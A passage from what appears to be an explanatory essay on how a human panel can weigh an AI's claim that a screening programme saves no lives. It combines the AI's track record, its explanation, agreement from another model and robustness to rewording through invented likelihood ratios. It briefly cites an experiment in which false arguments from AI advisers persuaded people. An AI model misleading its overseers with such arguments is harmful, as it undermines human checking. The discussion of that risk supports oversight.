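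The same distinction applies to screening. Suppose the panel gives the AI a 25% chance of being right that the programme saves no lives, and that checking would take three weeks. If the AI is right, thousands of people a year are having tests and treatment for nothing, so the check is well worth three weeks, and might be even if the chance were only 5%. Closing the programme because of that 25% chance would be much riskier.

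An AI can write reports faster than any panel can check them, so the panel would have to choose which to investigate by how likely each is to be right, how much is at stake, and how much work checking would take. Investigation also can't settle the value question of how many false alarms to accept. A panel that refuses to be moved by arguments on that question keeps its own limit, which may be no better than the AI's.

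### One calculation for the screening programme

The panel can combine these kinds of evidence by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio for each. The calculation below covers only the factual claim that the programme does not lower deaths, which the panel gives a 10% chance before consulting the AI. In an invented record of 40 settled questions about screening programmes, the AI's verdict was "no benefit" for 18 of the 20 programmes without a benefit and 8 of the 20 with one. The likelihood ratio for its verdict is therefore 90%/40%, or 2.25. The ratio for the explanation is the invented one from earlier, and the last two ratios come from the experiments on model agreement and rewording.

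| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that there is no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's own view | – | 10% |
| The AI says there is no benefit | 2.25 | 20% |
| Its explanation convinces the panel | 1.33 | 25% |
| A second company's model agrees | 1.6 | 35% |
| The answer survives rewording | 1.5 | 44% |

The final figure is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The same tempting misreading of the trials could convince the panel, mislead the second model and persist through every rewording. In the extreme case, once the explanation has convinced the panel, the last two results would be equally likely whether the AI was right or wrong, so their ratios would be 1 and the probability would stay at 25%.

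The AI's record affects how convincing people find its explanation. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, false arguments succeeded 67% of the time when people knew the adviser had always been right, and 21% when they knew it had always been wrong. If the panel raises its estimate because of the AI's record, and then finds the explanation convincing partly because of that record, it counts the record twice. It could avoid this by having some members judge the explanation without knowing which system wrote it or how well that system has done.

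How much the models' agreement is worth matters less if the panel has the statistician recalculate from the trials' own tables, a check with a ratio of 20. If the claim passes, its probability rises from 25% to 87%, or from 44% to 94%. If it fails, the probability drops to 6% or 14%. Even at 87%, the panel would have to decide whether a 13% chance that the programme saves lives justifies the false alarms.
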